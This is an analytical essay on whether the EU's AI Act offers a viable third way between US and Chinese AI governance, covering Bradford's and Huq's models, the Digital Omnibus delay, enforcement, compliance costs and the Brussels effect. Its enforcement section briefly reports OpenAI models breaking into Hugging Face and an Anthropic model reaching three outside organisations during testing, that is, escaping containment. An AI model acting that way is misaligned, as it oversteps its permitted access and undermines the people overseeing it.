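# Is a European "third way" of AI governance between the US and Chinese models viable?

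## What the European third way is, and what would make it viable

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act of 2024. The act's supporters present it as part of a third way of governing technology. They say the United States leaves AI mostly to companies, China uses it to serve the state, and Europe uses law to protect people from both. Some of them hope other democracies will follow. Critics answer that the most capable AI systems come from American and Chinese companies, and that a bloc that builds little AI cannot keep setting the terms for it for long.

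The best-known version of this picture comes from *Digital Empires: The Global Battle to Regulate Technology* (2023) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. The book covers the whole digital economy, including privacy and antitrust, and AI is only one part of it.

### Three models and two kinds of battle

Bradford calls the United States, China and the EU digital empires because each exports its way of governing. The United States does this mainly through its technology companies, China through equipment and infrastructure, and the EU through its rules. She sees each as having a regulatory model based on its own idea of what technology is for.

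Under the American, market-driven model, companies make most of the decisions. The economic argument for limiting government's role is that intervention dulls innovation, and the political argument is that speech stays free when government stays out of the internet. The Chinese, state-driven model serves the Communist Party's aims of technological leadership and control over what citizens say to one another. For years Beijing regulated its technology companies lightly, and in return they monitored and controlled their users on its behalf. When the largest companies grew more powerful than Beijing wanted, it used antitrust law against them.

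Like China's model, the European, rights-driven model gives government a strong role, but in Bradford's account European law is supposed to strengthen citizens against both technology companies and the state. It also treats free speech as one right among several, to be balanced against privacy and human dignity, whereas American law tends to put speech first.

| | Market-driven (US) | State-driven (China) | Rights-driven (EU) |
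|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Mostly companies; government steps in for national security | The party-state, with companies as its helpers | Legislators, regulators and courts |
| In whose interest | Innovators, and individuals who want freedom from government | The state's economic strength and the Party's hold on power | Individuals as holders of rights; democracy; fair markets |
| Main legal tools | A liability shield for platforms; light antitrust enforcement | Censorship, surveillance, antitrust campaigns | Data protection, platform and competition law, the AI Act |
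| Usual criticism | Exposes privacy and democracy to companies | Serves repression | Slows innovation and may restrict speech |

These are general tendencies. Bradford grants that markets do not always prevail in the United States, or rights in Europe, but she argues that each government falls back on its own principles when it faces a hard trade-off.

The models conflict in two ways. In a vertical battle, a government fights companies that operate on its territory, usually foreign ones, as when Congress in 2024 ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. In a horizontal battle, governments fight each other, as the United States and China do with export controls on chips. One kind can turn into the other, as when European plans to tax American technology companies ended in treaty negotiations between states.

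Bradford expected the rights-driven model to gain ground in these battles. *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation* (2025), a long review of her book by the University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, sets out her reasons. Scandals at American companies had led citizens of democracies, including Americans, to doubt the market-driven model. The European model offered them a middle course between the American one, which she calls too permissive, and the Chinese one, which she calls too oppressive. European rules were also already spreading beyond Europe, because companies applied them worldwide or other states copied them, a process she had earlier named the Brussels effect. She expected democracies to gather around something like the European model, while China's model kept its appeal elsewhere.

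Huq objects that disgust with Facebook explains why a country might want more regulation, but not why it would want Europe's.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act applies the rights-driven model to AI by scaling duties according to risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four risk levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

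The second level, high-risk systems, covers AI used for purposes the Act lists as sensitive, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan, and AI built into regulated products, such as the safety component of a surgical robot. Providers must manage risks, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and check each system against the Act's requirements before selling it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The third level requires disclosure, such as telling users that a chatbot is a machine. Most AI falls into the fourth level, which adds no new duties.

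A separate chapter, absent from the Commission's first draft in 2021, deals with general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, though the rules are lighter for openly released models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives providers one way to show that they comply.

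Enforcement is split, with the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervising general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Those fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 2024 text sets a higher maximum for banned practices, 7% or €35 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after gaining these powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

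National authorities police most high-risk systems, but preparations are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact.

### What "human-centric" means, and how the Act's architects defended it

EU documents call the goal of all this human-centric AI. The phrase appears in the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019 and in the first article of the AI Act. It means that AI should be a tool that serves people's well-being, that humans should stay in control of it, and that fundamental rights limit its use. No one can test a hiring program for human-centricity itself, so the phrase gets its content from specific duties, such as human oversight or the right to an explanation of a decision.

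The AI Act also has a commercial side. Its purposes under Article 1 include improving how the EU's internal market works and promoting the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), Marion Ho-Dac of Artois University describes the Act as a product safety law that also makes protecting fundamental rights a primary objective.

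The three politicians most closely tied to the Act stressed different halves of that. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who steered the bill through the European Parliament with the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, spoke mainly about protection when Parliament adopted it in March 2024. He said the first binding law of its kind would outlaw unacceptable practices and defend workers and citizens. Tudorache emphasized democratic control, saying that the Act tied AI to the values on which European societies rest. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, presented it as industrial policy and called the December 2023 deal a launchpad for European startups.

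Breton's version depends on rules creating trust, and on trust making people buy and use the technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner now in charge, still argues this way, according to a summary of POLITICO's reporting in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The closest precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Huq cites a 2022 study which found that the GDPR had not raised people's trust in the organisations that collect their data. Benifei has moved from defending the AI Act's text to demanding that it be used. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to act on its own initiative.

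### Is the European model rights-driven?

The sharpest criticism of the label came from groups that wanted a stronger law. In April 2024 nine organisations, including European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now and Amnesty International, jointly published *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). The statement credits the Act with two measures the coalition had campaigned for, assessments of a system's effect on fundamental rights and a public database of high-risk systems, and calls its partial bans an important signal. But it objects that the Act protects people less whenever the state is the one using AI.

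The broadest exemption is for national security. The Act does not apply at all to systems used only for that purpose, even if a private company builds or runs them. The coalition warns that a government could therefore invoke national security to introduce mass facial recognition without any of the Act's safeguards.

The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Truthout's *EU's AI Act Falls Short* lists the exceptions, which are searching for trafficking victims, preventing terrorist attacks and arresting suspects of certain violent crimes. The Act does not ban running facial recognition on recorded footage afterwards. It bans emotion recognition in offices and classrooms but not in police stations or at border posts.

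Migration authorities get the lightest treatment. They and the police register their high-risk systems in a closed section of the database, so the public cannot even find out that an authority uses one. The EU's large migration databases have until 2030 to comply. European companies can also export systems that they may not sell at home. A statement on EDRi's website calls the result a "parallel legal framework" for these authorities, and Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Computer Weekly that migrants and racialised people would be the first affected. Ibsais (2025) argues in *AI at the Borders* that the border exemptions risk undermining rights that the EU's own Charter guarantees.

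The negotiators replied that they had put safeguards around the exceptions. For instance, police need approval from a judge or an independent authority before they use live facial recognition, except in urgent cases. Ella Jakubowska of EDRi conceded that some safeguards "have been won", but the coalition says police can get around too many of them. It says one supposed safeguard would let police use facial recognition on recorded footage if they suspect any crime, which is a lower bar than existing data protection law sets.

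The governments could also point to a treaty that leaves national security to the member states. Critics respond that the EU's Court of Justice has never accepted this as a blanket exemption, and that the Charter requires each case to be judged separately. The critics seem right in principle, though the Charter and data protection law still bind the police where the AI Act does not, and national parliaments can go further than the AI Act. A Slovenian group writing in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025) asks its parliament to do so.

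Bradford's definition covers protection against both companies and the state. On paper, the AI Act provides much of the protection against companies. Its protection against the state is weakest where the state has the most power over people, so "rights-driven" describes how Europe regulates employers and banks much more accurately than how it regulates its own border guards.

### Do the three models explain what states do?

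Huq makes a more fundamental objection. Bradford argues that states regulate differently because they believe different things about markets, government and the individual. Huq sets aside what the US, China and the EU say, compares what they have done, and concludes that Bradford's models explain China reasonably well and the other two poorly.

Huq argues that the US government does not believe in leaving markets alone, because it keeps turning commercial networks into instruments of power. Military spending helped create Silicon Valley, and the CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories. In 2021 the Commerce Department pressed TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, into handing over information about its customers. The National Security Agency buys Americans' browsing records from data brokers.

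His European evidence is more mixed. The treaties of 1951 and 1957 that began European integration were about markets and did not mention individual rights. European law long shielded platforms from liability much as American law does. Five years after the GDPR took effect, authorities had still not decided some 85% of complaints, according to noyb, a campaign group that files such complaints itself. Another study found that the law cut the personal data companies captured by about a tenth but made the people whose data they still collected easier to track. Much of this evidence shows that Europe delivered rights poorly, not that its legislators cared about something else, and Bradford had already listed weak enforcement among the European model's main faults.

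China fits its label because the party-state uses digital tools on the whole population for political control, and Huq finds that it does so more regularly than the United States or the EU. It relies on security bureaucracies much older than the internet. But Huq notes that China's privacy law is partly a response to public anger about the abuse of data, so the same measure can serve the Party and protect citizens.

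Huq instead bases his account on interests. In each jurisdiction, he argues, an elite that spans government and industry shapes digital policy to suit itself. He says strict rules are easy for the EU to adopt because its enforcement apparatus and its technology industry are both weak. Foreign companies bear the costs, and no strong domestic lobby objects. He calls this a "regulatory simulacra state", a state that produces the appearance of regulation. Unlike Bradford's account, his implies that European enthusiasm for strict rules should fade as European companies start to bear the costs.

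The 2026 postponement of the high-risk rules seems to support that, but it also counts against Huq's premise that digital regulation meets little resistance at home. Still, if Huq is even partly right, nobody can predict the future of European AI rules from European values alone.

### Bradford's second thoughts

Bradford has since revised part of this picture. In a reply also titled *Digital Empires*, she responded to three reviews of the book that a German journal of international law published in 2025, and conceded the main point of one of them. *It's Worth to Look Beyond the Empires* (Tuchtfeld, 2025) had observed that the American-European alliance she hoped for against digital authoritarianism had not formed. American technology companies now stood with the Trump administration, which had announced that it would treat European penalties on them as tariffs and retaliate. Any such penalty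 therefore risked immediately becoming a dispute between governments.

She writes that she had never predicted a political change of this kind in the United States. She had worked on the book while the Biden administration was moving closer to Europe, but a coalition "no longer seems within reach". She also accepts that Washington has been borrowing from the state-driven model, with export controls and more intrusive surveillance. She partly accepts Tuchtfeld's other complaint, that counting only three models leaves out those of Brazil and India. She agrees that they deserve more attention but says they do not yet have a comparable reach.

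Bradford sees the debate in the EU turning from how to protect digital rights to whether Europe can afford to. She dates this shift to the 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. She thinks the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one, but concludes that the greatest threat to the European model may be the EU's own "dwindling internal commitment" to it, rather than anything Washington does.

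That is a large concession, and it brings her closer to Huq than she was in 2023. A commitment that one report on competitiveness can weaken within a year or so seems more like a political bargain than a settled ideology. She adds that the EU must develop technology as well as regulate it, and reduce its dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. This test differs from the book's main one, which was whether others would follow.

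### Three senses of "viable"

Much of the argument about the third way is never resolved because people judge its viability by different tests. There are at least three, each more demanding than the last.

The most modest version of the third way is that Europe governs the AI used in Europe on its own terms. This requires rules that are in force, authorities that apply them, and companies that comply or pay fines. Europe would still be governing if its parliament amended those rules. It would fail if it dropped a duty because of a foreign government's threats, or kept the duty in law but never enforced it.

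A second test is whether companies outside Europe or foreign legislatures adopt the rules. Huq's complaint about the missing step applies here. Adoption is evidence of European influence only if the European text, or the cost of complying with it, helped cause it, which rules out a country that regulates AI for its own reasons and in its own way.

The most demanding test is capacity. Europe would need enough computing power, models and skilled people of its own, or enough alternative suppliers, that no one could dictate its choices by threatening to cut off access. Officials call this digital sovereignty.

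Europe could pass or fail each of these tests independently of the others. If it enforced its law at home while companies sold a separate version everywhere else, it would pass the first test and fail the second. It could also pass the second before the first. Colorado passed a law resembling the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in May 2024, but those rules will not apply in Europe before December 2027. Even if countries on every continent copied its rules, Europe might still run its hospitals on models that an American company or the American government could switch off. And it could build a strong AI industry by giving up the rules that distinguish its approach from the American and Chinese ones.

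In practice the first and the last are harder to separate, because a supplier's government can use dependence as leverage against the rules. A regulator that can legally take a model off the market will hesitate if public services have nothing to replace it with.

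## Can Europe keep its rules under pressure from industry and Washington?

People who expect Europe to give up its AI rules usually argue that the rules hold European companies back, so those companies and the American government will press politicians until the rules are gone. Even if the rules don't hold companies back, politicians could still give in to that pressure because they mistakenly believe the rules do.

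### Does regulation hold European AI back?

Mario Draghi's September 2024 report is the most influential version of the first step. It counted about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. Only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. Nearly 30% of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that came to be worth over $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad. Draghi blamed this partly on overlapping rules, and also on fragmented markets and a shortage of capital for growing companies.

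In a speech a year later, in September 2025, he said the AI Act's first rules, including the bans, had taken effect without major complications. But he wanted the EU to pause the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems, until it better understood their drawbacks.

Bradford had already disputed the link between strict rules and weak companies in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She argues that American companies lead because of features of the American system that Europe has not managed to copy, and she names four European weaknesses:

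- The single market is still fragmented, so a start-up that expands across the EU meets different languages and national laws.
- Capital markets are thin, so a growing company often has to look for American money.
- Bankruptcy law in many member states punishes founders who fail, which discourages risky ventures.
- Europe attracts and keeps too few talented people from abroad, while immigrants founded many of the leading American technology companies.

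The timing supports her. Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated European markets well before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the AI Act's high-risk rules have never applied to anyone, so these rules can hardly explain why Europe has few large AI companies. At most, companies may have invested less because they expected them.

But regulation still has drawbacks, even if Bradford is right. When Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied Google's app store in 2022, they found that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Draghi and Bradford agree about most of the causes, but they disagree about how much Europe would gain by loosening its rules while the other problems remain. Bradford seems to have the better case on that question.

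### What the rules would cost one small firm

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with ties to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, estimated that the Commission's draft of the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave the example of a business with a turnover of €10 million and one high-risk product. Such a business would pay up to €400,000 to comply, or about 40% of its profits.

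The Center had taken its numbers from a study that CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, had helped to write for the Commission. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which traces the €400,000 to the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS had estimated that setting one up from nothing costs between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The Center had probably added one year's maintenance to the top of that range.

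If the firm makes medical devices, it only has to extend the quality management system that the law on medical devices already requires. If it sells software for sorting job applications, it may well have no such system, and would then pay about €264,000 to €401,000 in the first year and about 7% of its profits in each later year. The Center's figure is thus a worst case for the first year, and CEPS agrees that such costs matter to small firms.

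For this firm, the difference depends on whether we assume it already has a quality management system. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff left such systems out of their own assessment because they believed most companies making AI already had one. That is plausible for manufacturers but much less so for young software companies.

To reach €31 billion, the Center seems to have added 17% to all AI spending, although the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS took to be about 10% of the total. Correcting that alone would bring the figure down to roughly €3 billion, and companies that already do some of the required testing would pay even less. According to Tech Monitor, Mueller himself said the debate depended on what share of systems count as high-risk, and the Center stood by its forecast. Both sides had a stake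 in the result. Haataja and Bryson call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, and the Commission had commissioned the CEPS study.

Newer evidence is thin, because no firm has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. A cost of €31 billion reappeared in March 2026 in the headline of *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an article by Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), head of the trade association DIGITALEUROPE. She argued that makers of machines and medical devices already struggle with the cost of existing rules. But these companies are the most likely to have a quality management system, so their complaint is about duplication.

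The EU's legislators have since conceded part of the critics' case. The European Parliament and Council wrote in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, that the burden of complying had been "heavier than expected". They also let all small and medium-sized companies set up a simplified quality management system, an option the original Act had reserved for the very smallest. Commission staff had left quality management systems out of their estimate five years earlier.

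### Pressure from European capitals, companies and Washington

The first serious attempt to remove binding rules came from inside the EU. In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. The French start-up Mistral and its German rival Aleph Alpha had lobbied for lighter rules.

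The three governments lost on the main point, because the December 2023 deal made the duties on general-purpose models binding. Only the idea of a code survived from their proposal, and it became the voluntary Code of Practice.

Industry tried again in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause or grace period. The general-purpose rules took effect on schedule that August, but on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk ones.

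American pressure grew over the same months. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) recounts that he blamed Europe's digital rules for its late start in AI and urged it to follow the American free-market approach. In August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. On 24 November, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told EU ministers in Brussels that they could have a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs if they changed their digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called this blackmail.

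Lutnick's offer cannot have caused the Commission's proposal, which came five days earlier. Washington may still have had some influence, since the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that EU officials were discussing changes to the AI Act with the Trump administration. But the proposal fits European industry's demands better than American ones. It postponed the high-risk rules, which Draghi and European manufacturers had complained about, but kept the timetable for the rules on the most capable models, which bind mainly American companies. Lutnick mostly complained about platform and competition law, which the Digital Omnibus on AI does not change.

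### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. Some accounts give other dates because Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, decided on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The law firm Cooley compares the old deadlines with the new ones:

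| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

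The existing bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce those duties all stayed in force. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the disclosure rules for chatbots and deepfakes were not deferred either.

Besides the ban on non-consensual sexual images, legislators added one on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans also cover general systems that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Legislators also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. The office can carry out on-site inspections and impose fines in these cases. The law therefore applies later to employers and banks, but the largest technology companies face a stronger regulator.

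The official reason for the delay was missing technical standards. The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms, for instance that a system must be accurate to an appropriate level. A harmonised standard turns these requirements into procedures and tests, and the law presumes that a company that follows the standard complies. Without one, each company must decide for itself what is appropriate, and a regulator may later disagree.

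The European standards bodies were late. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards and expected most of them only at the end of 2025 or in early 2026. It estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to apply one standard, and called for a delay of at least 12 months. A company that received a standard in February 2026 would have had only until August to apply it. National authorities were also behind schedule, so some delay was hard to avoid, regardless of the lobbying.

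### Did it buy time or roll back rights?

The legislators see the amendments as only a delay and say they do not reduce the level of protection. They set fixed dates, whereas the Commission had wanted the start to depend partly on when standards were ready. They also rejected some of the Commission's cuts. For example, the Commission had proposed that providers should no longer have to register systems that are used in a listed area but that they themselves judge not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council kept the registration in a simpler form.

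In November 2025, 127 civil society organisations warned that the Commission's wider package, which also reopened the GDPR, would be the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Much of their concern was about data protection, but several changes to the AI Act are also permanent. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. More companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias. Most of the Act will no longer apply to AI in machinery, which will be covered by machinery law instead. The Commission must write equivalent requirements under that law by August 2028.

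The sixteen-month delay will let many more high-risk systems avoid the rules even after they start to apply. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the omnibus makes clear that this covers every later copy of the same model. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. The original Act also contained this exemption, but the delay gives companies more time to qualify for it. Software changes often, which should limit how long systems stay exempt, though the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid improving their products.

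On balance, the omnibus is mainly a postponement, with some real losses for the people the Act was meant to protect. Most of the law survived and parts of it grew stronger, so the omnibus does not show that Europe cannot keep its rules. A second postponement in 2027 would be much more damaging, especially if the standards were ready by then.

### Enforcement against model providers

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026 to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the AI Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. If a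 company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine the company if it still does not answer.

The summer's security incidents presented a harder case. OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

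On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office is using them against two of the most important American AI companies despite threats from Washington. It has not yet had to decide whether to penalise either company, which is when those threats would matter most.

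It first faces a legal problem. The AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act does not cover them. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model supports their view, because it excludes models used for research before they go on the market.

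The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. But that phrase seems to refer to tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and these were accidents. The second reply, which looks stronger, is that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would add little. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

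This matters beyond the two cases because companies may use a model internally for months before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it to the public. If the lawyers are right, European law would be weakest when the newest models are least understood. MLex reports that lawmakers and legal experts are already asking whether the AI Act needs an update.

### How AI safety researchers judge the frontier rules

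Safety researchers who have taken a public position mostly want the EU to keep these rules and use them. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter. In November 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, in an open letter to EU leaders. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also argue that enforcement would benefit European companies, contrary to what the Act's industry critics say.

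One commitment in the Code of Practice requires a company to decide who owns each serious risk, who monitors it, who oversees risk management as a whole and who independently checks that it works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) finds that these measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, but says the division of responsibilities needs clarification and offers companies a checklist.

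The open letter's main criticism is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, such as how much compute a company used or what its safety tests found. That would take many more experts than the few dozen on the AI Office's evaluation team. Parliament and the Council wrote in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus on AI that the Commission should give the office enough staff and money, but the preamble creates no legal duty.

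## Do companies and other countries follow European AI rules?

Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe the EU's ability to regulate markets beyond its borders on its own, without treaties or threats, because companies do not want to lose its consumers. It means more than American companies obeying the AI Act for their European customers, which any exporter would have to do.

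The effect has two forms. In the de facto form, a company applies an EU rule to products it sells outside Europe, although no law there requires it to. In the de jure form, a legislature outside the EU adopts rules modelled on European ones. The first can lead to the second, because a company that has already adapted its products everywhere has a reason to lobby for matching laws at home.

Some writers also count the AI Act's reach over foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* lists this reach separately, which seems right because a company can follow the rules for European users without following them for everyone else.

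### Bradford's five conditions

*Taking Empires Seriously* (Reichman and Purnhagen, 2025) lists the five conditions that Bradford thinks the Brussels effect depends on. AI meets some of them better than others.

- The market must be large. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and Mok, in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that their pull is no weaker for AI than for earlier digital services.
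- The regulator must be capable. The EU has long experience of writing detailed product rules, but its AI standards came late and it employs few people who can evaluate a frontier model.
- The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, since a company that meets the strictest law usually meets the others too. For frontier models they are. California's law on these models caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, while the EU can take 3% of a company's turnover. The pledge that executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed at the White House in September 2026 has no legal force at all, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out.
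- The targets must be unable to move out of reach. A bank can shift its trading to another country to escape a tax, but consumers mostly stay where they are, so an AI company gains nothing by moving its headquarters. It can still decide not to sell in Europe.
- The product must be hard to split by region. AI meets this condition only in part. Training a frontier model costs so much that nobody would train a second one for Europe. But features, filters, notices and default settings are software, and a company can switch them on or off by country.

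Reichman and Purnhagen add that these conditions can change. Other regions could build markets with looser rules and as much purchasing power as Europe's. In privacy, the United States already promotes an alternative to the GDPR whose members include Japan, South Korea and Canada.

### Two forecasts from 2022

While the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), expected parts of the law to have considerable influence outside the EU. They thought companies would probably also sell EU-compliant medical devices, some worker-management systems and some legal software in other markets. They expected less influence on credit scoring, where markets are more regional, and on government systems. They also thought other countries would copy parts of the law, especially countries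 that trade heavily with the EU.

Alex Engler's forecast in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* was more cautious. He agreed that the European rules would influence AI in manufactured products elsewhere, because a factory that makes two versions needs two production lines and two sets of tests. He also expected the rules to affect worldwide platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from users in every country at once. But he thought a company that builds separate hiring systems for separate customers would follow the rules only in the systems it builds for European customers, because code is much more flexible than a production line.

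Siegmann and Anderljung differ from Engler mainly on the fifth condition, the cost of making separate versions for Europe and other markets. Siegmann and Anderljung stressed that a company may have to change a fundamental feature early in development and then maintain two versions in parallel. Engler thought a company could drop the expensive duties, such as human oversight and quality management, outside Europe.

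Most of this disagreement is still unresolved, because the high-risk rules that both studies focused on will not apply before December 2027. The available evidence comes from the rules for general-purpose models and from older European laws.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*.

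Despite its refusal, Meta must still comply with the law. Kodama and Chen explain that it must demonstrate compliance by other means, and the Commission has warned companies in this position to expect more requests for information. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The refusal may also have more to do with Meta than with Europe. By June 2026, Meta was the only major American developer still resisting federal reviews of its models, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

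A long list of signatories therefore shows that companies want an easy way to comply in Europe, but not that they treat people elsewhere any differently. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of the companies that mention the AI Act in their public disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and the largest group of these is American. This doesn't show that the law changes what they do outside Europe either, because a company that sells in Europe would mention it anyway.

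### Products that arrived late or not at all

Several companies have kept AI products out of Europe, at least for a time:

| Company | Product | What happened in the EU | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after its American launch | GDPR |
| Meta | Meta AI, its assistant | Arrived in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch | GDPR |
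| Meta | Llama models that process images | Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold them, and the licence for Llama 3.2 excluded EU-based developers from using them | GDPR |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months late | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple | Live translation through AirPods | Arrived in December 2025, about three months late | Digital Markets Act |

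The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. Apple argued that opening its systems to other companies' devices and apps could endanger users' privacy. Meta had difficulty training AI on Europeans' personal data, which the Irish privacy regulator asked it to delay in June 2024.

These cases count against the de facto effect, which depends on a company finding it cheaper to offer one compliant version worldwide than two versions. A company that releases a product in America but holds it back in Europe because of European rules has shown that it can treat the regions differently. Similarly, after Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, OpenAI gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training to get the service restored.

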